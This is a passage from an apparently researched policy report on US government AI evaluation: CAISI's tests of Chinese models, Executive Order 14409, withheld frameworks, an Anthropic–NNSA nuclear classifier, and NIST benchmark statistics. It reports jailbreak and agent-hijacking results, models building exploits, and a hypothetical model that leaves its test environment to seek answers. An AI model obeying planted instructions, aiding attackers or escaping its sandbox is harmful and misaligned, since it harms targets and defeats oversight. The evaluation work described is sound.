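| Competitive standing | Share of tasks solved, in several fields | The best American model led on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking |
| Competitive standing | Downloads from model-sharing platforms | DeepSeek's had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025 |
| Cost | Expense of reaching similar performance on 13 benchmarks | One American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best |
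| Security | Whether planted instructions could hijack an agent in a simulated environment | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to obey than those using American frontier models |
| Danger | Responses to openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, a way of wording prompts to get past refusals | DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent, American models to 8 percent |
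| Censorship | Inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in answers | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as American models |

NIST treated hacking skill as a kind of performance, so it counted DeepSeek's weakness at hacking among the model's shortcomings. That makes sense for a company choosing a model to test its own defences, but for someone worried about cyberattacks, it is good news that a freely available model is worse at them. Lutnick presented the results as a reason to buy American, saying they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

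CAISI's next DeepSeek report, in May 2026, focused even more on competition. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures had suggested about two months. CAISI said it had committed to the benchmarks in advance, which makes it harder to pick tests that produce a convenient answer. Two of the nine used tasks withheld from the public.

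CAISI combined the nine scores using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

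Hacking was one of five equally weighted fields, so programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning made up four-fifths of the weight behind the "eight months" figure. CAISI reported no results on hijacking, safeguards or censorship this time. It found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI published this result even though it was unwelcome news for American companies, which is some evidence that it was doing more than promoting them.

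### GLM-5.2 and the shift towards danger

The report on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, devoted much more space to danger. These are the main measures in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026):

| Kind of measure | What CAISI measured and how | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Building exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome, with points for each stage reached | 21.4 percent, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Claude Mythos Preview |
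| Danger | A set of difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 percent, against 70.5 for GPT-5.5 |
| Danger | Refusals of 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose | Refused most, even with a jailbreak |
| Danger | Refusals while building exploits, in ten tasks | Never refused |
| Danger | Refusals of sensitive biology questions | Answered far more often than American models, but less often than other Chinese ones |
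| Security | Hijacking through emails, calendar entries and documents in a simulated workspace | No publicly known attack worked, but it held out less well than American closed models against attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it |
| Competitive standing | Seven benchmarks in software, science and mathematics, combined with the hacking results | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |

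CAISI left out cost and censorship, though it did find room for Z.ai's revenue and stock-market value.

GLM-5.2 usually refused hacking requests that stated a criminal purpose, but it would build an exploit if the request gave no such purpose, so a criminal could get one by leaving out the reason. CAISI also warned that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its refusals, which therefore offer limited protection even if the model refuses reliably in tests.

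In the biology test, CAISI graded whether GLM-5.2 complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were accurate, so the result does not measure dangerous capability. A model that gave long, confident and useless instructions would do worse on this test than one that refused, even though neither would help anyone make a weapon. To measure that capability, CAISI would have had to check the answers' accuracy or test whether people could use them.

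CAISI also limited the text each model could process, to a weighted total of one million tokens (short pieces of text) per task in the puzzle test. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but an attacker with more money can let a model keep trying. The scores are better read as GLM-5.2's performance within a fixed token limit than as the most it can do.

### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the question of timing

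In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3. For part of the test, they allowed 100 million tokens for an attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. They found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

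With only one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be below 1 percent or above 40 percent. If it is 10 percent, someone who tried the same attack on 20 similarly weak networks could expect to break into two of them. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

On the V8 exploits, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. CAISI's own report gave GLM-5.2 21.4 percent on that benchmark, a larger difference than its stated margin of error would suggest. A change in how the testers ran the benchmark may explain the difference. Small gaps between scores in different reports mean little. The gap in the most dangerous capability was large. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on a target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

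The joint report came out four days before Moonshot was due to release Kimi K3's weights. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after Z.ai released the weights, when it could still warn defenders but could no longer affect the release. UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cyber tasks, which gives officials a second assessment of both models.

Z.ai itself decided to delay the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3. On 14 August the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 is also in NIST's list of the centre's work. Two weeks is long enough for a cyber test like the one on Kimi K3, which took seven days from that model's first release, although the testers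 ran only a selection of their tasks.

### Executive Order 14409 step by step

By then the White House had given the NSA a formal role in testing American models. This followed Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking capabilities in April 2026. President Trump postponed an order on the subject in May and signed it on 2 June. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had proposed 90 days of early access to new models. The final version cut this to 30 days.

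The text in the Federal Register sets out a process that would work roughly like this:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead work on a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. They consult others, including NIST.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA.
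3. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The idea is that they use the model to find and fix weaknesses, especially in critical infrastructure, before attackers can exploit them.
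6. The developer decides when to release the model more widely. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

Under the order, the 30 days in the fourth step come before the release to trusted partners, which may be earlier than the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, two months before the public. This step is often simplified. Breaking Defense (2026), for instance, described the 30 days as coming before publication.

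To get the results to people who can use them, the order also calls for a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These are sensible uses of a danger test, and they don't require the government to be able to stop a release.

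The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. It also notes that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract hackers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), developers have little ability to challenge a designation because the record is classified and the order sets no standard for the decision.

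In practice, developers may not be entirely free to decline voluntary testing. The government has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills. A developer that fears a similar order has a reason to show its model to the NSA early, but also a reason to worry about how the NSA will use the results.

### The August framework

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and that a White House official said they had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that the framework was meant to explain how a developer asks whether its model is covered, who the trusted partners are, and how the government must protect a model it has borrowed.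 These protections include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and leaks by insiders.

Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House reviewed the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cited a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room. Smaller and open-source developers worried that the framework would entrench closed models from the largest companies. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* had raised a similar fear about compulsory tests in May, and argued that the market should design the tests instead.

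The choice of trusted partners may affect competition more than the tests do. A bank that gets a powerful model a month early can fix its software before its rivals can, and a security company can build a product around it. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what a partner does. Such criteria would let outsiders check whether the government chose a partner because many people depend on it or because it was well connected, without revealing anything about how the NSA tests models.

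### Biology, chemistry and models that act on their own

The order's benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not become a covered frontier model. CAISI's agreements and TRAINS are meant to cover such a model, since their remit includes biological and chemical weapons. But CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no measurement of whether a model helps people make a weapon. Its November 2026 draft guide to uplift studies suggests that the centre is still working out how to measure this well. A study that follows novices through laboratory work would also be hard to fit into 30 days.

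Loss of control is less central to the order. The White House finished the framework only weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies during tests. A hacking benchmark can measure whether a model is able to do this, but not whether it would do so without being asked. Two models that each build working exploits for 20 of the 41 flaws in V8 would get the same score, even if one stays inside its test environment when it finds a way out and the other leaves to look for the answers. A company would be much more worried about running the second model.

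CAISI did not test for behaviour of this kind in any of its three 2026 reports on Chinese models. The hijacking tests come closest, but they measure whether a model obeys an outsider's instructions, not what it does on its own initiative. Testers can use a version without safeguards to find out what a model can do, but to test its propensities they need the version that customers will use, in conditions that resemble ordinary work.

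### Protected or narrowed?

Calling this work national security may well have saved it. The 2024 agreements built partly on an executive order that Trump revoked on his first day in office, but CAISI renegotiated them and added three more developers. TRAINS also gained members. NIST's consortium, which was less closely tied to security, lost its working groups on capability evaluations and red-teaming.

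Fear of Mythos probably explains part of the growth. The three new agreements came about a month after Anthropic's announcement, and the administration might have wanted to test such models even if it had never used the word "security". The security label better explains why testing survived 2025, before most officials had seen a model that frightened them.

The argument that the national security label narrowed the work is weaker for weapons than for loss of control. The Biden administration had already described TRAINS in terms of national security, and biology and chemistry stayed in CAISI's mandate under Trump. But the Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in federal policy from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. Security agencies are used to looking for adversaries, and no adversary is involved when a model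 escapes from its own developer's test. This may also explain why CAISI's mandate covers covert behaviour only in adversaries' AI.

The narrowing may not last. On 5 June 2026, three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that requires AI systems adopted for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Somebody will have to test for those qualities, and a model that ignores its operators would fail the test whether or not a foreign government had tampered with it. The NSA and CISA also helped write the October guide to handling AI incidents, which suggests that security agencies will be interested in loss of control once it resembles a security breach.

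## Classified nuclear testing and the loss of published results

Metrology depends heavily on publication. Laboratories trust one another's measurements partly because they can repeat each other's work and look for mistakes. If a government tests AI models in secret, its officials may learn a lot about those models, but researchers elsewhere learn nothing about how to test the next one. The case for accepting that loss is strongest when the tests concern nuclear weapons.

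### Why the answer key is secret

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Department of Energy responsible for American nuclear weapons. Its staff can judge a model's answers about weapons because they know how the weapons work. A physicist without a security clearance could spot an obvious mistake but might not be able to tell a nearly right answer from one that only sounds right. Testers need to make that distinction because only the nearly right answer could help someone build a weapon.

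Publishing the marks for a model's individual answers can reveal sensitive information, even if the testers write nothing about weapons themselves. If ten conflicting guesses about a weapon detail circulate in public, and a model repeats a different one in each of ten conversations, the marks would show which guess is correct. A total score reveals much less, provided the questions stay secret.

Hacking tests rarely raise this problem, because testers can mark an exploit by running it.

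### How Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier

Anthropic began working with the NNSA in April 2024 to find out whether its Claude models could help nuclear weapons spread. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of the models in a secure environment. The two then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. They did it in four steps:

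1. The NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of warning signs. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied, and ran them through the classifier. This let the company test it without showing users' conversations to the government.
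4. The NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels, and Anthropic revised the classifier and tested it again.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had flagged 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

These figures are good, but they come from a small test. The classifier's only errors were missed concerning prompts. It missed 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts and mislabeled 3.8 percent of all prompts, so about 73 percent of the prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic used more than 300 prompts, so perhaps 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a 5 percent chance of labeling all 80 correctly.

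In real use, almost all nuclear conversations are harmless. If 100,000 of them include 10 dangerous ones, a classifier with the same detection rate and a false positive rate of only 1 percent would flag nine or ten dangerous conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones. After Anthropic deployed the classifier, events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless.

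The test prompts also came from the same source as the warning signs, so the test may be weak evidence of whether the classifier would catch a spy who approaches the subject in a way the NNSA did not anticipate. Some evidence comes from outside the test, where the classifier caught deliberately concerning prompts sent to Claude by Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know that the company had deployed it.

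The NNSA's year of red teaming examined what Claude could tell a user, but Anthropic's announcement gives figures only for the classifier, which measures what a user seems to want. Outsiders can copy the method of using artificial prompts to work despite secrecy restrictions, which is a contribution to measurement, but they cannot check whether the NNSA chose the right warning signs or how much Claude knew.

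The work may also have had a commercial side. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the first year of the partnership as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. That would help Anthropic serve the government as a customer as well as protect the public.

Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have another route to the nuclear weapons laboratories through their agreements with CAISI, which allow classified tests. Ten national laboratories belong to the TRAINS taskforce, which advises on those tests. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no nuclear results, so outsiders know much less about this route than about Anthropic's.

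### The June instruction to CAISI

The case for secrecy is weaker for most of what CAISI tests, but in June 2026 the government began to restrict publication of those results too. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the White House carried out Executive Order 14409. The instruction came amid fears that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

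Anthropic had already announced Mythos's hacking abilities, however, so criminals could learn that the model was good at hacking without CAISI. Anthropic also released a public version with extra guardrails that same week. According to the Journal's sources, some officials also believed that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing, so rivalry between agencies may have played a part.

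Senator Ted Budd objected to the pause in a letter of 26 June. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". According to his office, he argued that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Much of this argument was commercial, and it would apply less well to a report that embarrassed an American company.

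### What the centre published after June

On 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press story that the centre, by then called CAISSI, "has stopped publishing its research". The record in NIST's own publications is more mixed. They include a report on a workshop about AI incidents, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report is easy to mistake for the centre's work, but it came from NIST's cybersecurity programme.

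| Date in 2026 | Publication | Who produced it | Contents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Test results | CAISI |
| 23 July | Assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills | UK AISI and CAISI | Test results | UK AISI and CAISI |
| By 16 October | Key practices for AI incidents | CAISSI, the NSA and CISA | Guidance | NIST |
| 2 November | Report on a workshop held on 14 May | NIST's cybersecurity programme | Participants' views and plans for future work | NIST |
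| 24 November | Draft guide to uplift studies, open for comment until 22 February 2027 | CAISSI | Methods | NIST |

The Associated Press's wording was too broad, since the centre had published guidance only weeks earlier and published a draft on methods about two weeks later. It is more accurate for test results. The two assessments in the table date from July. NIST also lists work on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in mid-August, but the centre's autumn publications in the table contain advice rather than results.

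All three of those models are Chinese. American models appear in the July reports for comparison. The reports found that Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the best American models, but they were not meant to help anyone decide whether the American models were safe to release. The pause seems to have mainly affected the models that Americans use most.

Researchers can criticise and improve the draft guide, and they may well learn more from it than from another set of scores. But they need to see at least some of CAISSI's studies to tell whether it follows its own advice.

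### A seven-page framework

The government also withheld the rules for its new voluntary tests. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued four government bodies on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). TechRadar reported that the group wanted an injunction to stop agencies withholding unclassified records.

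The first reply came quickly, but officials had redacted nearly everything of interest in its 132 pages, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. He learned little except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were involved in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer on the case, told him that keeping such rules secret was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes.

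In September Protect Democracy narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. On 30 October, however, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records fill 60 pages:

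- The framework itself takes up seven pages and is dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and an exemption for privileged communications, such as those with the president or with government lawyers.
- A draft executive order on AI security, also seven pages long, is dated 24 May. The government withheld it as privileged, and said it was the record that dealt with the framework's legal authority.
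- The other 28 records are emails and one letter to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September. They identify "trusted partners" cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government said it had drawn the partners from companies' confidential customer lists.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these exemptions by 6 November.

According to the list of refusals, the first message about trusted partners came more than five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were apparently clearing companies for early access before they had settled the rules. If partners come from developers' customer lists, a hospital or water company that was not already a customer may have had less chance of being chosen.

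The government has a reasonable case for hiding parts of the framework. Publishing how capable a model must be to count as covered, for example, might help a hostile state learn something about what the NSA can test. But the government could publish the review procedure without revealing the test questions. Telling a small developer whom to contact, how long a review takes and how to dispute a result would not help anyone break into a computer. Banks similarly publish how to complain about a declined payment without explaining how they detect fraud.

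Protect Democracy goes beyond the evidence when it says the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The June order does not authorise compulsory approval, and because the government has withheld the framework's text, nobody outside the process can tell whether the framework itself puts pressure on companies.

ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued in September that lawmakers writing rules for frontier AI needed to see the administration's own rules. In August, a group of senators had suggested a compromise in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). They called for a public framework set in law and, in the meantime, an unclassified explanation of the government's policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

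### Moving the centre towards the White House

Secrecy makes the testers' independence more important, because outsiders cannot check the results and have to trust whoever produced them. On 12 October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

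That is a fair reason, given how little influence CAISI had when the government restricted Anthropic's models. But the plan would make the people running the tests answer to Cairncross, one of the officials who had told CAISI to pause its public reports.

The centre is poorly placed to resist improper requests. MeriTalk reported that its last permanent director, Chris Fall, had left, and in early November the head of NIST was still filling in. An acting director who also runs the rest of NIST has less time to notice an improper request, and lacks the independence and fixed term that might make it possible to refuse one. Transformer pointed out in July that the centre's duties were not set out in law, so the present administration or a new one could change them without asking Congress.

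There is no direct evidence that anyone has altered a test result, but nobody outside government would be able to tell if someone had. Officials could choose not to publish an unfavourable finding about an American company, and outsiders could not distinguish that choice from one made for security.

### How publication catches mistakes

Because the two July reports are public, outsiders can see that they give GLM-5.2 different scores for building exploits, and can ask what changed in the test. CAISI also described its benchmarks, setup and statistics in appendices to the GLM-5.2 report, so a researcher with access to the same tasks could try to repeat some of the work.

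A classified test can have the same kinds of error. Software may mark a successful attack as a failure, or the testers may stop a model before it has finished. These errors matter more in a classified test that affects who gets a model first, but far fewer people can find them.

Cleared teams can replicate one another's work without publishing anything. Three agencies are responsible for the classified cyber benchmark, so in principle they can do some checking of each other's work, but CISA is probably too depleted to win a technical argument with the NSA. The Brennan Center noted in June that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and had been without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office.

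Secret work can be good science if competent people repeat it and are free to disagree. It contributes much less to the wider field, because university researchers and other governments cannot build on it. For nuclear weapons this loss is probably justified, since the missing details have few legitimate uses. For hacking, the same secrecy does more harm, because many people who defend computers would benefit from better tests.

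### Research centres as outside reviewers

On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Mingyan Liu to add some outside checking to the cyber tests without making them public. The Department of Defense would appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the tests. These centres do long-term research and are usually managed by a university or non-profit. Liu named MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud computing services under the FedRAMP programme.

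Liu accepts that adding another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. The delay could be a problem when the government has a model for at most 30 days, but the reviewers could work alongside the NSA instead of waiting for it to finish.

If the NSA and the reviewers worked separately, they could also estimate how much both had missed. Suppose the NSA finds 20 ways in which a model can break into a test network and the reviewers find 15. If 12 are the same, the reviewers have found 60 percent of the NSA's list, which suggests they find about 60 percent of everything. Their 15 would then be 60 percent of about 25 ways in total, and the two teams together have found 23. If only 5 are the same, the estimate rises to 60, and the teams have missed half of them. The calculation assumes the teams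 search independently. If both try the obvious attacks first, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

The proposal does less to make the reviewers independent. Liu counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, but a centre that depends on Department of Defense contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of that department, that its threshold is wrong. Congress could reduce this problem by choosing the reviewers itself, or by requiring them to send their full reports to its intelligence committees.

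The public would still see nothing unless the reviewers also published a short unclassified statement, like the explanation and annex that the senators requested. It could give the number of tasks they repeated, how often they disagreed with the NSA's grading and whether they reached the same decision about the model. None of this would reveal a task. Outsiders would learn far more about the quality of the test from a disagreement rate of, say, 20 percent than from an assurance that experts had reviewed it.

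## Whether measurement methods carry over from products to dangers

NIST has been more open about how to test AI than about what its tests found. In early 2026 it released AI 800-2, a draft guide to running automated benchmarks, and AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmark scores. In November it released SP 2400-801, a draft guide to uplift studies. Supporters of the spillover argument expect money spent on measuring products to also help governments measure dangers. They are right if such methods work as well for hacking and pathogens as they do for office software.

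### Planning a benchmark with AI 800-2

CAISI wrote AI 800-2 for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or independently test AI, though NIST expected better evaluations to help buyers too. The guide draws on CAISI's experience evaluating frontier models with American developers. Here, some of the method passed from frontier testing to ordinary users, which is the opposite direction from the one in the spillover argument.

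The guide divides an evaluation into three stages. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, summarised the main advice:

1. **Define the objective and choose a benchmark.** Evaluators write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They also record whether the benchmark measures that quality directly or only serves as a proxy.
2. **Design and run the test.** They settle the prompts, settings and scoring rules, and look for faults. Internet access needs particular care, because a model may look up the answers.
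3. **Analyse and report.** They state the uncertainty and avoid claiming more than the benchmark can support.

A tester with 100 programming problems and another with 100 hacking tasks could follow nearly all of this advice in the same way. They would differ over proxies, because a programming problem is a small piece of the work a buyer wants done, while a chemistry question is a long way from making a weapon. Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem in October 2026, the first from its partnership with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark should help agencies judge the chemistry risks that models pose. Anyone who follows AI 800-2 when using a benchmark like this would have to explain how a model's score relates to what a person could do with the model's help.

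Smith also reported that automated benchmarks suit tasks that are structured, easy to verify and stable over time, and work less well when people are part of the test. Hacking fits this description much better than laboratory biology does. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. A laboratory that gains its experience with automated benchmarks may therefore get better at testing for hacking than for biological weapons, whichever is the greater danger.

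The network's July guide has a similar bias in scope. It mostly covers capability tests that a computer can grade. It excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, propensity tests and uplift studies, though the network may cover these later. NIST said the network's earlier consensus reflected CAISI's work, including AI 800-2, and the July guide builds on both.

### Two kinds of accuracy

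If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 72 to 88 percent.

Whether that interval is right depends on what the tester wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or how well a model does on the benchmark's questions, from generalised accuracy, or how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. If the model gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80 percent. The interval of 72 to 88 percent applies to its generalised accuracy, because a different 100 questions might have been easier or harder.

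Most models are less consistent than that, so there are two sources of variation. Some questions are harder than others, and the model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. Let B be the variance between questions and W the average variance within a question. With n questions and k attempts at each, the standard errors are:

- for benchmark accuracy, √(W / nk);
- for generalised accuracy, √(B / n + W / nk).

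At 80 percent accuracy, B and W add up to 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. If B is 0.12 and W is 0.04, a single run of the 100 questions gives a standard error of 2 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 4 for generalised accuracy. Running every question five times reduces these to 0.9 and 3.6. Repeated runs therefore greatly reduce the error in benchmark accuracy, but reducing the error in generalised accuracy mainly requires more questions.

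A company that will use a model only to fill in its 100 standard forms needs to know the model's benchmark accuracy, while one that will give it new work every day needs to know its generalised accuracy. NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a buyer who confused the two measures could pay extra for an advantage that may not extend beyond the test.

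The same distinction applies to CAISI's test on 41 known flaws in V8. Benchmark accuracy describes how well a model exploits those 41, while a bank worries about flaws that nobody has put in a test. Generalised accuracy covers the wider population of flaws, but it assumes that the tested ones are a fair sample. Attackers don't choose their targets at random, and those who can exploit only 5 percent of flaws will look for that 5 percent.

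### What a mixed model adds

The main technique in AI 800-3 is the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), which has long been used in other fields but is uncommon in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. CAISI used the same formula in the item response model that compared DeepSeek V4 with American models. The evaluator treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population, usually normally distributed, and estimates how widely they vary.

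NIST tried the method on results from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. It gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to a plain average, but with narrower confidence intervals. Unlike an average, it also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, were especially hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty ratings poorly predicted which questions the models would get wrong.

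Another example comes from two sets of questions in BIG-Bench Hard, one about simple tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. Models averaged about 83 percent on both. When they repeated a question, they were more consistent on the table questions than on the logic questions, but their performance also varied more from one table question to the next. A user could therefore learn which kinds of table question not to give the models, but would find their mistakes about logic harder to predict.

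Researchers can apply the same mathematics to safety benchmarks. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fits these models to repeated answers to the same prompts, including prompts from BBQ, which tests for social bias, and SafetyBench. It gives each prompt its own baseline, so that repeated answers to one prompt do not count as independent evidence. However, a model's answers to such prompts reveal little about whether it could help someone cause a catastrophe.

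The method is weaker when the event is very rare. GLMM estimates rely on a mix of successes and failures. If no model has done the dangerous thing in a test, the data are consistent with any sufficiently low ability or propensity, and the estimate depends on what the evaluator assumed beforehand. NIST acknowledges that GLMMs need more assumptions than plain averages, and says evaluators can check some of them. But evaluators cannot use 100 ordinary questions to check whether an assumption holds for events that happen once in 10,000 tries.

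### No dangerous acts in 100 trials

The usual formula for the standard error also fails here. If a tester runs a model 100 times and it never does anything dangerous, the formula gives √(0 × 1 / 100), or zero, as if the tester had proved the model safe.

A better approach is to find the highest rate of dangerous acts that would still leave a 5 percent chance of a clean result. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no dangerous acts in 100 trials is (1 − p)^100. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3 percent. For larger tests, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of trials:

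| Rate the tester wants to rule out | Clean trials needed | Dangerous acts in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 100 |

A buyer would rarely need near 30,000 trials to choose between two document-summarising programs. That many trials would cost $30,000 at $1 each, but a trial in which an agent works for hours could easily cost $50, which would bring the total to $1.5 million.

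The trials also have to be independent. A tester might run 300 scenarios 100 times each, for 30,000 trials. If the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the repetitions add no information, and the tester can rule out only rates above about 1 percent. AI 800-3's distinction between variation within and between questions is very useful here, arguably more so than in the product tests NIST used to illustrate it.

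Small grading errors also matter much more. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reported that wrong answer keys distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. For instance, a model that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Rare dangers are an extreme case. If grading software wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless trials, 30,000 trials produce about 300 false alarms, alongside perhaps three real dangerous acts. People can read 300 transcripts, but they may never look at the acts the software misses. If it misses one in five, the true rate could still be nearly 4 percent after 100 trials without a flag.

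### Average results and extreme ones

An average is useful to buyers because they use a product many times. If a model summarises 10,000 records a month and 2 percent of the summaries need correcting, the buyer can estimate the cost of correcting those 200.

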